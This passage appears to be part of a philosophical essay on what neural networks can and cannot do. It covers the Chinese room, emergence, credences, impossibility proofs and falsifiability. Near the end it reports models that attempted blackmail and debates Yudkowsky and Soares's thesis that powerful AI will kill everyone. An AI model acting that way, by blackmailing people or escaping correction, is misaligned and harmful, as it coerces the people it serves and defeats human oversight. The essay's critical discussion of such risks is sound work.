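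The Churchlands argue that the Chinese room doesn't apply to neural networks, because networks transform patterns of activity and don't fundamentally work by following rules for symbols. Searle replies that an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can. He also replaces the room with a gym full of people, each playing a neuron, none of whom knows Chinese. The Churchlands point out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain knows English either. They calculate that a fair imitation of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths, and they say we can't be sure in advance that such a system could not think. Searle is right about equivalent computations, and today's networks run on ordinary digital chips. But the gym adds little to his original argument, because his opponents never said that the individual parts would understand.

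The Churchlands call the question of which of the brain's causal powers matter for thought "an empirical matter, to be tried and tested". That seems right about the brain's workings, but it is less clear what test would settle the question for a machine, since they agree with Searle that passing the Turing test isn't enough.

Conversational machines have not settled the question either. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks dismissed the Chinese room argument partly because the room would be absurdly slow, so its failure to understand did not show whether a fast computer running the same program would understand. ChatGPT later answered him in good Chinese at conversational speed. By his old argument it should understand Chinese, but Brooks admits in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that he still thinks it doesn't, and that his two positions are inconsistent.

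### What the word "emergent" adds

Some people defend premise 4 by saying that intelligence emerged from neurons and will emerge from artificial networks too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, criticised this use of the word in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007, republished on Read the Sequences). He argues that calling something "an emergent phenomenon" doesn't explain it. Taken literally, the label fits everything larger than a quark, and learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't help anyone make new predictions about it. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

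He suggests deleting the word to see what is lost. "Large networks have shown emergent abilities that nobody predicted" means nearly the same without "emergent", so premise 1 doesn't depend on the word. His complaint supports premise 2, since a word that predicts nothing can't supply the missing theory. But it weakens premise 4, or at least this way of defending it, because without the adjective, "understanding will be an emergent property of larger networks" becomes "larger networks will understand", which is a prediction with no reason given.

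Yudkowsky is a little hard on the word "emergence", because some definitions do have content. Bedau's implies that we shouldn't expect a short cut that avoids simulating the system, but we can't use it to predict what the simulation will produce. In *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer*, cardboarddreams separates two easily confused uses of the word. We can call consciousness emergent after observing it in creatures with brains, but this gives very little assurance that a property we hope for will appear in a system we haven't built.

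### Two, thirty or ninety per cent

Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion is weak, because "I can't rule it out" requires only a credence, or degree of belief, noticeably above zero. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla are asked whether a network will write a novel that wins a major literary prize, judged blind, before 2037. Ann's credence is 2 per cent, Ben's is 30 and Carla's is 90. All three can truthfully say they can't rule it out.

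Premise 3 is more demanding, because it rules out confidence that the behaviour won't appear. Ann is 98 per cent confident that it won't, so she can't accept that premise and keep her number unless she has one of the grounds for confidence that the repaired version allows. But if nobody can foresee what networks will do, Carla isn't justified in being 90 per cent sure that one will win the prize either. Of the three, only Ben's credence is compatible with having no grounds for confidence either way, and the argument gives no reason to prefer his 30 per cent to 20 or 60. Ann and Carla may both have further evidence, perhaps about how judges choose or how quickly machine-written fiction is improving. They would then have to defend their numbers with that evidence, not by saying that nobody knows what networks will do.

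New surprises may not reduce their disagreement. Suppose a network shows an unexpected talent for short stories, and all three agree that this was twice as likely if a network will one day write a prize-winning novel as if none ever will. Under Bayes' rule, Ann's estimate rises from 2 to about 4 per cent, Ben's from 30 to 46, and Carla's from 90 to 95. Their estimates are still about as far apart as before.

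The conclusion doesn't give a date either. Ben can't rule out any year from 2027 to 2036 for the first such win. But the first win can come in only one of those ten years, so his credences for them must add up to his original 30 per cent, an average of 3 per cent a year. He can agree that a breakthrough next year can't be ruled out and still think the odds against it are more than thirty to one.

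## Has anything been proved impossible for neural networks?

Ann could defend her 2 per cent much more easily if somebody had proved that no network can write a prize-winning novel. Mathematicians have proved several limits on what networks can do, and some authors claim to have proved that no machine will ever match a human being. In the paper that discusses Bender and Koller's claim about GPT-2, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five groups, according to why a model might fail at a task. The task might be uncomputable, so no program could do it even with unlimited time. It might be computable but intractable, so every program for it would take impossibly long. A fast program might exist, but training on a feasible amount of data might never find it. The network's design might be too limited to represent the solution. Finally, the task might not be a computation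 at all.

Guerzhoy also distinguishes people who assert a limit, and therefore need a proof, from people who say only that there may be one. He finds that even the arguments he can state mathematically are far from proved, usually because cognitive scientists can't yet describe the human ability well enough, or because we can infer little about typical cases from a result about the hardest ones.

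### Gödel's theorem and the infallible mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument from uncomputability in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then it can't prove G, so G is true.

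Lucas argued that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He reasoned that everything a given machine can prove corresponds to some formal system, so there is a sentence G that the machine can't prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. He applied this argument to every machine.

But Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but Lucas's argument requires her to know it about a system that covers everything she could ever prove, which would be too complicated for anyone to write down. Even experts make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of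 the founders of modern logic, spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

So the argument needs mathematicians who are consistent and know that they are. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), specialists including Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman worried about such assumptions of infallibility, and rightly did not suggest that any existing theorem could avoid them. Turing replied in his 1950 paper that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, but this doesn't mean they can know that none remain. A fallible mathematician might be equivalent to a fallible machine, which can assert G just as she does. Language models, for example, produce contradictions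 quite often, and they can also write out Gödel's argument and state that G is true.

### Tasks that take too long

Computer scientists usually call a task tractable if some program can do it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If the number of steps doubles each time n grows by one, the task soon becomes infeasible. Adding 10 to n multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand, and adding 100 multiplies it by about 10³⁰.

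P is the class of problems that programs can solve tractably, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check tractably. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but Quanta Magazine (2023) points out that solving one seems to require trying many possibilities. If P and NP were the same, some algorithm could easily solve enormous sudokus, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proofs of mathematical theorems. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it, so most proofs that a problem is intractable assume this or something similar.

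The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that computers would run into this kind of difficulty if they tried to think as we do. When you move a cup, the tea in it moves too, but the colour of the walls stays the same. You know this without checking all your beliefs to see which have changed. Working out what an event changes and what it doesn't is called the frame problem, and its general form is intractable. If each of 100 beliefs might be relevant to a question, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of relevant beliefs.

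People don't solve the general problem either. They often overlook relevant facts and mostly manage anyway. Guerzhoy therefore reads Fodor as arguing only that human-level thinking may be intractable for computers. A proof that finding the exact answer every time is infeasible would not rule out a network that uses shortcuts that sometimes fail.

Guerzhoy also replies more generally to people who think that human-level language is intractable. He argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and no physical process can do so tractably, then either P equals NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an accident. The argument has a small gap, because intractability concerns how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and evolution solved the problem at one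 size, with a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to do it. But Guerzhoy is right that anyone who calls human-level language intractable has to explain how it arose.

### What one layer cannot do

Some limits on networks are undisputed theorems. A single artificial neuron of the oldest type takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are its parameters. "Exclusive or", or XOR, is the rule that the output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To follow this rule, the neuron would need parameters that meet four conditions:

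- b ≤ 0, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0, because the output must be 1 when only x₁ is 1
- w₂ + b > 0, because the output must be 1 when only x₂ is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, removing one b from the sum can't make it smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of parameters works.

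A hidden layer solves the problem. If σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, the formula σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable parameters. They knew that networks with more layers could solve the XOR problem, but their intuition was that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile". That intuition turned out to be wrong, though their theorems are still true. Guerzhoy notes that people can also read their argument as a broader claim that even networks with several layers could not handle complex functions at any available size, but Minsky and Papert never proved this.

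The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and co-authors introduced in 2021, can lead people to apply a theorem too broadly in the same way. Guerzhoy takes it to compare language models with n-gram models, which choose each word based only on a fixed number of preceding words. However large that number is, an n-gram model provably can't add two arbitrary integers, because the digits of a long enough sum won't fit within it. This theorem applies to today's language models only if they work the same way as n-gram models.

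Today's models have their own limits. Nearly all are transformers, networks built from attention layers like those in the Pythia models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive steps before it produces the next token. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, as a result, a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems that a certain type of shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve.

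If someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups, such circuits probably can't track the ball through every possible number of swaps. A transformer may name the right cup in a single pass after twenty swaps, and a deeper one may do so after more, but if a widely believed assumption about these circuits is correct, every transformer will fail at some number of swaps.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. Suppose the ball starts under cup 2, and the swaps are 2 with 5, 1 with 3, and 4 with 5. The model can write that the ball is now under cup 5, then still under cup 5, then under cup 4. Each step requires only the last position and one swap. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written steps may grow as a power of the length of the input. Many current chatbots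 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they aren't restricted to what a single pass can do. Like universal approximation, this result shows that suitable parameters exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are really about learnability. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. A large enough network could probably represent such a model, so the question is whether it would learn one from text.

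van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and that a program which behaves like a human exists. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find such a program by machine learning. She has error-free data, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

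Her data are pairs of a situation and something a human might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations in human-like ways. The standard is extremely low, because the program only has to do slightly better than guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries. Her chance of finding one and its margin over guessing can both be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ, where n is the length of the description of a situation and d is some fixed number.

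The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string of n binary digits with a label, 0 or 1. They are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and they must work out which is true. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

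Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked. She could give it the strings and labels as if they were situations and human behaviour, test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the procedure many times, and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, almost certainly none does. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If Hirahara's assumptions are correct, that is impossible, so no such learning method exists.

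van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to show that they behave quite differently from humans.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it changes what the method has to learn from. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any source of examples that a fast program could generate, including sources unrelated to people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything of this kind, which computer scientists have broadly accepted since the 1980s.

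Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", every step of the proof would still work, yet networks have been learning to classify those photographs since 2012. A similar substitution would show that no method can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a trivially easy task.

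Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, which rules out most of the data that a program could generate. The known examples of unlearnable data are things like the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. People can carry out such procedures with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include them, but Guerzhoy replies that the written steps might then be part of the data, which would make learning easier. Without those steps, some of the behaviour might be unlearnable, but this hardly counts against human-like AI, since nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key.

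van Rooij and colleagues say that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so that the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they made it easier in some respects but may have made it harder in others, because she has to cope with arbitrary data. To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. They would also have to take account of the fact that a network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Some designs suit photographs very well, and there might be one that suits human behaviour.

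His objection defeats the proof, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show that a network can learn to behave like a human. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

### An error that text predictors cannot avoid

In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a limit on learning that does apply to language models. Suppose a model's training text mentions many people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of those mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. By a statistical rule due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, about 20 per cent of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be for people whose birthdays the training text never mentioned.

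A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to birthdays of people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date for each of these people from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. As a result, almost a fifth of the birthdays the model writes will be wrong, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

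This theorem applies to calibrated models trained only to predict text, and to facts that follow no pattern. It therefore doesn't prove that chatbots will always make things up, although people sometimes cite results like this as proof. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why this training should lead to errors about facts that the text repeats, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. After pretraining, developers can also teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, or let it look up the birthday. The model may then predict ordinary text less well, but few users would mind. People face the same limit when they have to guess a stranger's birthday.

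### Minds that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model the brain is hard to place in Guerzhoy's classification, because they accept that a computer could run such a model if it existed. In their 2026 article, they count "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature" among the complex systems that mathematical models can't capture. That claim is too broad, since astronomers use mathematical models to predict eclipses centuries ahead and engineers use them to design safe bridges. Landgrebe and Smith accept, however, that partial models of complex systems can be useful, and they give language models as an example because these mostly get syntax right. The question is then how good a partial model has to be, which their general argument doesn't settle.

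Rapaport thinks a fairly rough model might be enough. He distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means producing the same behaviour by any method. Many AI researchers want only simulation. There is no standard human brain to copy, so a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range. Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can predictively model, which assumes much of what they need to show. One of the textbooks they cite describes complex systems as "algorithmic".

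Landgrebe and Smith also argue, more convincingly, that test scores are not good evidence against them. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a newer test, released in 2025 and including private code, compared with over 70 per cent on the older one, partly because the new tasks were harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test leaves open whether a model has the ability being tested. Flawed tests therefore weaken one objection to their claim that AGI is impossible, but they don't support the claim itself.

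Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains another famous argument about what language models can never do. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it spots patterns very well. After a while it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders as if it were the other. It manages small talk, and when the islander describes a coconut catapult she has made, it can send back something vaguely encouraging. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

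Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which gave no useful advice. They also asked it to add three and five. Today's chatbots can do the sum and give sensible advice about the bear. But developers train many of them on images and people's feedback as well as text, and Bender and Koller accept that a model with that kind of connection to the world could learn meaning. Their paper has also been on the internet for six years, so the question may well be in a current model's training data. GPT-3's arithmetic is a stronger counterexample, because GPT-3 learnt from text alone.

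Guerzhoy classifies the prediction that such models would fail at these tasks as a claim about learnability, which evidence can count against. But Bender and Koller also argue that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Guerzhoy treats this as a claim that understanding isn't the kind of thing such training could produce. Good answers about bears don't refute that claim, just as good answers in Chinese didn't refute Searle's argument.

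### How much confidence a proof can give

Even if someone produced an apparently sound proof that networks can't do something, it wouldn't justify complete certainty, because the proof might contain a mistake or not apply to real networks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account:

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Here X is the event in question, and A is the statement that the argument about X is sound and applies to the case at hand. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and P(X|not A) is the probability of X if A is false.

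Let X be the event that some neural network one day converses as well as an adult human, and suppose that someone publishes a proof that X is impossible. If the proof is sound, the probability of X is zero. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that it is sound, and would give X a probability of 40 per cent if it isn't. The formula then gives 0 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so X still has a probability of 2 per cent, entirely because the proof may be unsound.

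Ord and colleagues wrote about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and particle physics accidents, where a tiny chance of error can matter a great deal. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They estimate from retractions that at least one paper in a thousand has a serious flaw, and probably more, since journals retract only some flawed papers. Small errors are much more common. A survey of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results.

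"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three ways an argument can fail: its background theory may be inadequate, its model may not fit the situation, or its calculations may be wrong. This distinction helps locate the weakness in the proof about Dr. Ingenia. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident in the assumptions from complexity theory and 98 per cent confident in the mathematical steps, but Guerzhoy's objection leaves us only 30 per cent confident that the formal problem represents learning from humans. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 29 per cent that the argument is sound. If we would otherwise give human-level conversation a 40 per cent chance, the proof lowers that only to about 28 per cent. Checking the algebra again would hardly help, because nearly all the doubt is about the model.

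A second proof would help more if it didn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each of two proofs has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 400. But two proofs that both assume P and NP differ are not fully independent.

The same formula applies to people who think they have shown that networks are bound to reach human level. If they are 95 per cent confident in their argument and would otherwise give networks a 40 per cent chance of reaching human level, they should be 97 per cent sure that networks will reach it, not certain.

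A proof that convinced Ann, Ben and Carla would narrow their disagreement about the novel much more than another surprising network would. Suppose all three are 95 per cent confident in a proof that no network can win the prize, and would return to their original estimates if the proof turned out to be wrong. Carla's estimate of the chance that a network can win then falls from 90 per cent to 4.5, Ben's from 30 to 1.5, and Ann's from 2 to 0.1.

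## Which claims about AI's limits could be shown false?

Nobody has produced a proof that would settle Ann, Ben and Carla's disagreement about the novel, so they will have to wait and see. Waiting can settle it because their question specifies a prize, blind judging and a deadline. Many claims about AI's limits specify none of these, and some are so vague that no future event could count against them.

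### Popper's swans

Karl Popper points out in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that seeing any number of white swans doesn't justify the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan is enough to refute it. A black swan would also prove the claim that at least one non-white swan exists, but no number of white swans can refute that claim, because there may always be a black one that nobody has found.

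Popper thought that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that some possible observation would show it to be false. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, for example, and one working machine would refute it. Similarly, the claim that no network will ever do a certain task would be refuted by one network that did it.

In the table, T stands for a task whose result people can check, such as writing sonnets that satisfy a blind panel of poets.

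| Claim | If a network does T | If every network so far has failed at T |
|---|---|---|
| "No network will ever do T" | The claim is false | The claim is unproved, because a later network may succeed |
| "Some network will one day do T" | The claim is true | The claim is unrefuted, because a later network may succeed |
| "A network will do T by the end of 2030" | The claim is true, if this happens in time | The claim is false once 2030 is over |
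| "No network will ever truly understand", with no test named | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

A single network that does T would refute the claim "no network will ever do T", but the claim isn't true just because nobody has refuted it yet. Popper held that passing a test supports a theory only temporarily and doesn't even make it probable. That seems too strict, since a hundred varied failures surely make the next success less likely. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests. GPT-2's failure at a simple sum, for instance, was weak evidence about later networks.

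A claim that AI will do something "one day" can't be shown false unless it is tied to a theory. Chemists once inferred from the periodic table that an element with atomic number 72 should exist, and no failed search could have refuted that by itself. Then Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of the element's properties, so chemists knew what to look for, and they found hafnium. Similarly, a scaling formula might predict that networks will solve a type of problem once their training uses a certain amount of computation. That prediction is false if somebody trains such a network and it can't solve the problems.

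Repeated failure can also count against "one day" without a theory, but how much depends on when the believer expected success. Anyone can protect the claim from evidence by spreading the expected date over a long enough period. Suppose two people each give a 50 per cent chance that a network will ever do T. The first thinks that success, if it comes, is equally likely in each of the next 50 years. Twenty-five years of failure rule out half of her 50 per cent, so her estimate should fall to 25/(25 + 50), or about 33 per cent. The second spreads his 50 per cent evenly over the next 1,000 years, so after the same 25 years his estimate should still be above 49 per cent.

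Even a claim with a date can be hard to settle, because people can usually explain away a result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes this problem in science generally: researchers can often blame a failed prediction on a faulty instrument or another assumption instead of the theory. With networks, an enthusiast can blame a failure on a bad prompt, and a sceptic can attribute a success to answers in the training data. Either may be right. Popper accepted such explanations if they led to new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and discovered Neptune in 1846. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks a network memorised its answers can predict that it will fail on newly written questions.

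### Häggström's two hypotheses

In his 2017 post *Vulgopopperianism*, Häggström describes a type of debater who knows some Popper and likes the swan example, but forgets that few real disputes are as clear-cut. Whenever this "vulgopopperian" prefers one of two hypotheses, he finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the other hypothesis, and he treats the one he prefers as correct until somebody conclusively proves its rival.

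The post goes back to a seminar in Gothenburg in 2016, at which Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi criticised Häggström and Nick Bostrom for worrying about superintelligence, meaning machines that vastly exceed humans in general intelligence. Häggström's impression was that all of them thought such machines possible in principle. Intelligence comes from physical processes, and evolution is unlikely to have reached the best possible design with the human brain. They disagreed about whether people could build one within a century or so. Häggström puts the two positions roughly like this:

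- H1: Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not be able to achieve it by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- H2: Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström says Lappin and Dubhashi treated buildable superintelligent designs like non-white swans, so H1 could stand until someone refuted it by building one. They dismissed the evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility". For example, they cited one potential complication to reject Ray Kurzweil's whole proposal of scanning a human brain and copying its computational structure to faster hardware. This is only Häggström's account, and he notes that Dubhashi later attacked the post at length on Facebook.

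Häggström then imagines an opposite vulgopopperian, "O.V.", who dislikes H1. O.V. says that if H2 is false, there must be some concrete and provable obstacle, such as a theorem showing that a superintelligent design can only be found by searching blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Nobody has exhibited such an obstacle, so O.V. accepts H2 as overwhelmingly more plausible and can dismiss his critics' arguments as showing the "mere logical possibility" of H1. Häggström presents this reasoning as exactly as arbitrary as the view he attributes to Lappin and Dubhashi.

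He does show that Popper's asymmetry favours neither hypothesis. Both concern what happens by 2100, so neither is a universal claim like "all swans are white". Building a superintelligence by then would count against H1, and failing to build one would count against H2. But a supporter of H1 could still call a success in 2090 extreme luck, and a supporter of H2 could blame a failure on war or regulation. Even where the asymmetry applies, it doesn't support the vulgopopperians' view, because Popper never held that an unrefuted theory is true.

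Häggström also says it is reasonable to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically on the burden of proof, but O.V. doesn't establish that. Suppose the dispute were about whether a railway tunnel under the Atlantic will be within reach before 2100. We could easily invent a vulgopopperian for each side, but engineers would still have good reason to favour one, because they know a lot about the cost and difficulty of tunnels. So the mirror-image argument shows only that any preference between H1 and H2 has to come from evidence about brains, computers and past progress. That may be enough for Häggström, whose main complaint is that his critics ignored the evidence, and who told a commenter that he had no strong opinion about which hypothesis is true.

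### Standards that move after a success

A claim that AI will never do something can't be shown false if sceptics keep changing what counts as success. Suppose a critic says that a network that understood addition could add three and five. When a network does so, she asks for ten-digit sums, then word problems, then an explanation of why the method works, and after each success she says that this still isn't real understanding. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, admitted that his verdict on chatbots didn't fit his old argument about the Chinese room.

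Raising the standard is sometimes fair, because a success can show that a test was easier than it looked. Small models, for example, improved on multiple-choice exams largely by learning the answer format. Popper's rule about Neptune helps here too. A critic who says that the network has memorised common sums can name uncommon ones and predict that it will fail on them. If she says only that it isn't really adding, her claim has moved from the first row of the table to the last.

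Some critics of AI treat every failure as proof that a network understands nothing and every success as mere imitation, so no result could show their view false. Popper made a similar complaint about psychoanalysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who risks his life to save the child. Popper thought psychoanalysts could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so their theory ruled out neither.

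Probability theory makes this objection more precise. Suppose the critic is 60 per cent confident that a network doesn't understand addition. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of failing a certain test if it doesn't understand, and a 30 per cent chance if it does. If it fails, her confidence should rise to 0.54/0.66, or about 82 per cent. If it passes, her confidence should fall to 0.06/0.34, or about 18 per cent. She can't accept the first change and refuse the second, because failing the test is evidence that the network doesn't understand only if passing is evidence that it does.

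Enthusiasts who blame every failure on the prompt or on the network being too small are also making a claim that can't be shown false, unless they produce the better prompt or say how large a network would be enough.

People can also avoid refutation by revising a claim afterwards. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965 and later said he had never called its aims impossible. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) see no reason to rely on this later reading, because the 1965 article strongly suggests that AI progress had a limit.

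### Can a prediction of doom be tested?

People who expect a great deal from AI face the same charge. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AIs trained by anything like present methods will acquire goals very unlike ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs. The three are not neutral, since they founded an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of working towards the destruction of the world. They want the theory to make predictions that researchers can check on today's networks, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence.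 They think that without such predictions the theory resembles theology, because it describes nonexistent, immensely powerful beings and relies on long chains of abstract reasoning.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the evidence contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that attempted blackmail, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, but that as of November 2025 people had rarely if ever caught AIs doing so.

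This is in tension with their title, because evidence can't count against a theory that is compatible with everything. They could answer that the theory's natural predictions have failed and that its supporters now interpret it in a way that fits any result. Popper said much the same of Marxism. He thought its definite predictions about capitalism and revolution had failed, and that its supporters then defended it with excuses that predicted nothing new. To show that Yudkowsky and Soares have done this, Barnett and colleagues would need to compare the pair's predictions from before language models existed with their current claims. Barnett and colleagues don't do this in detail, and they leave open whether the early claims have changed or were always too vague.

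A claim that is hard to test may still be true. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters objected that logical arguments count as well as experiments. One added that certain dangerous behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, so we can learn little from their absence today. Popper thought an untestable theory could become testable. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first yielded no predictions that could have refuted it, and astronomers only later found ways to test it.

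People can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. Physicists know this because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of similar atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also say where it will be next week. If Yudkowsky and Soares can't offer anything similar, that is a good reason to doubt their near-certainty, but a much weaker reason to think the danger isn't real.

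Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem with their forecast. They expect developers to make advanced AI safe by testing and correcting successive versions, as engineers did with cars and planes, and they point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that weak systems improve in this way, since they expect the method to fail only when an AI has become too powerful to correct. An observation that both theories predict can't decide between them. Arthur Eddington's eclipse measurements of 1919 could help decide between Einstein and Newton because the two theories predicted different shifts in the apparent positions of stars. To make progress, the two camps would have to find some behaviour that only one of them expects from AI systems in the next few years.

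### Reports of machine reasoning

According to *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026), many reports that language models reason or discover new science also fail Popper's test. If a company announces that its model has found a new proof, outsiders usually can't search the training data to check whether the proof was already there. They can't reliably repeat the experiment, because companies keep updating their models. Without a transcript, they can't tell how much the researchers contributed through their prompts. They also rarely learn how often the model failed, and solving four problems is much more impressive if the team tried five than if it tried 5,000. The reports also don't show what the same researchers could have achieved without the model.

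Mossel therefore wants the training procedure, the model, the full transcript and the data to be public, along with an effective tool for searching the data. If the researchers claim that a model made them more efficient, he also wants to know who worked on the project and how much effort they put in.

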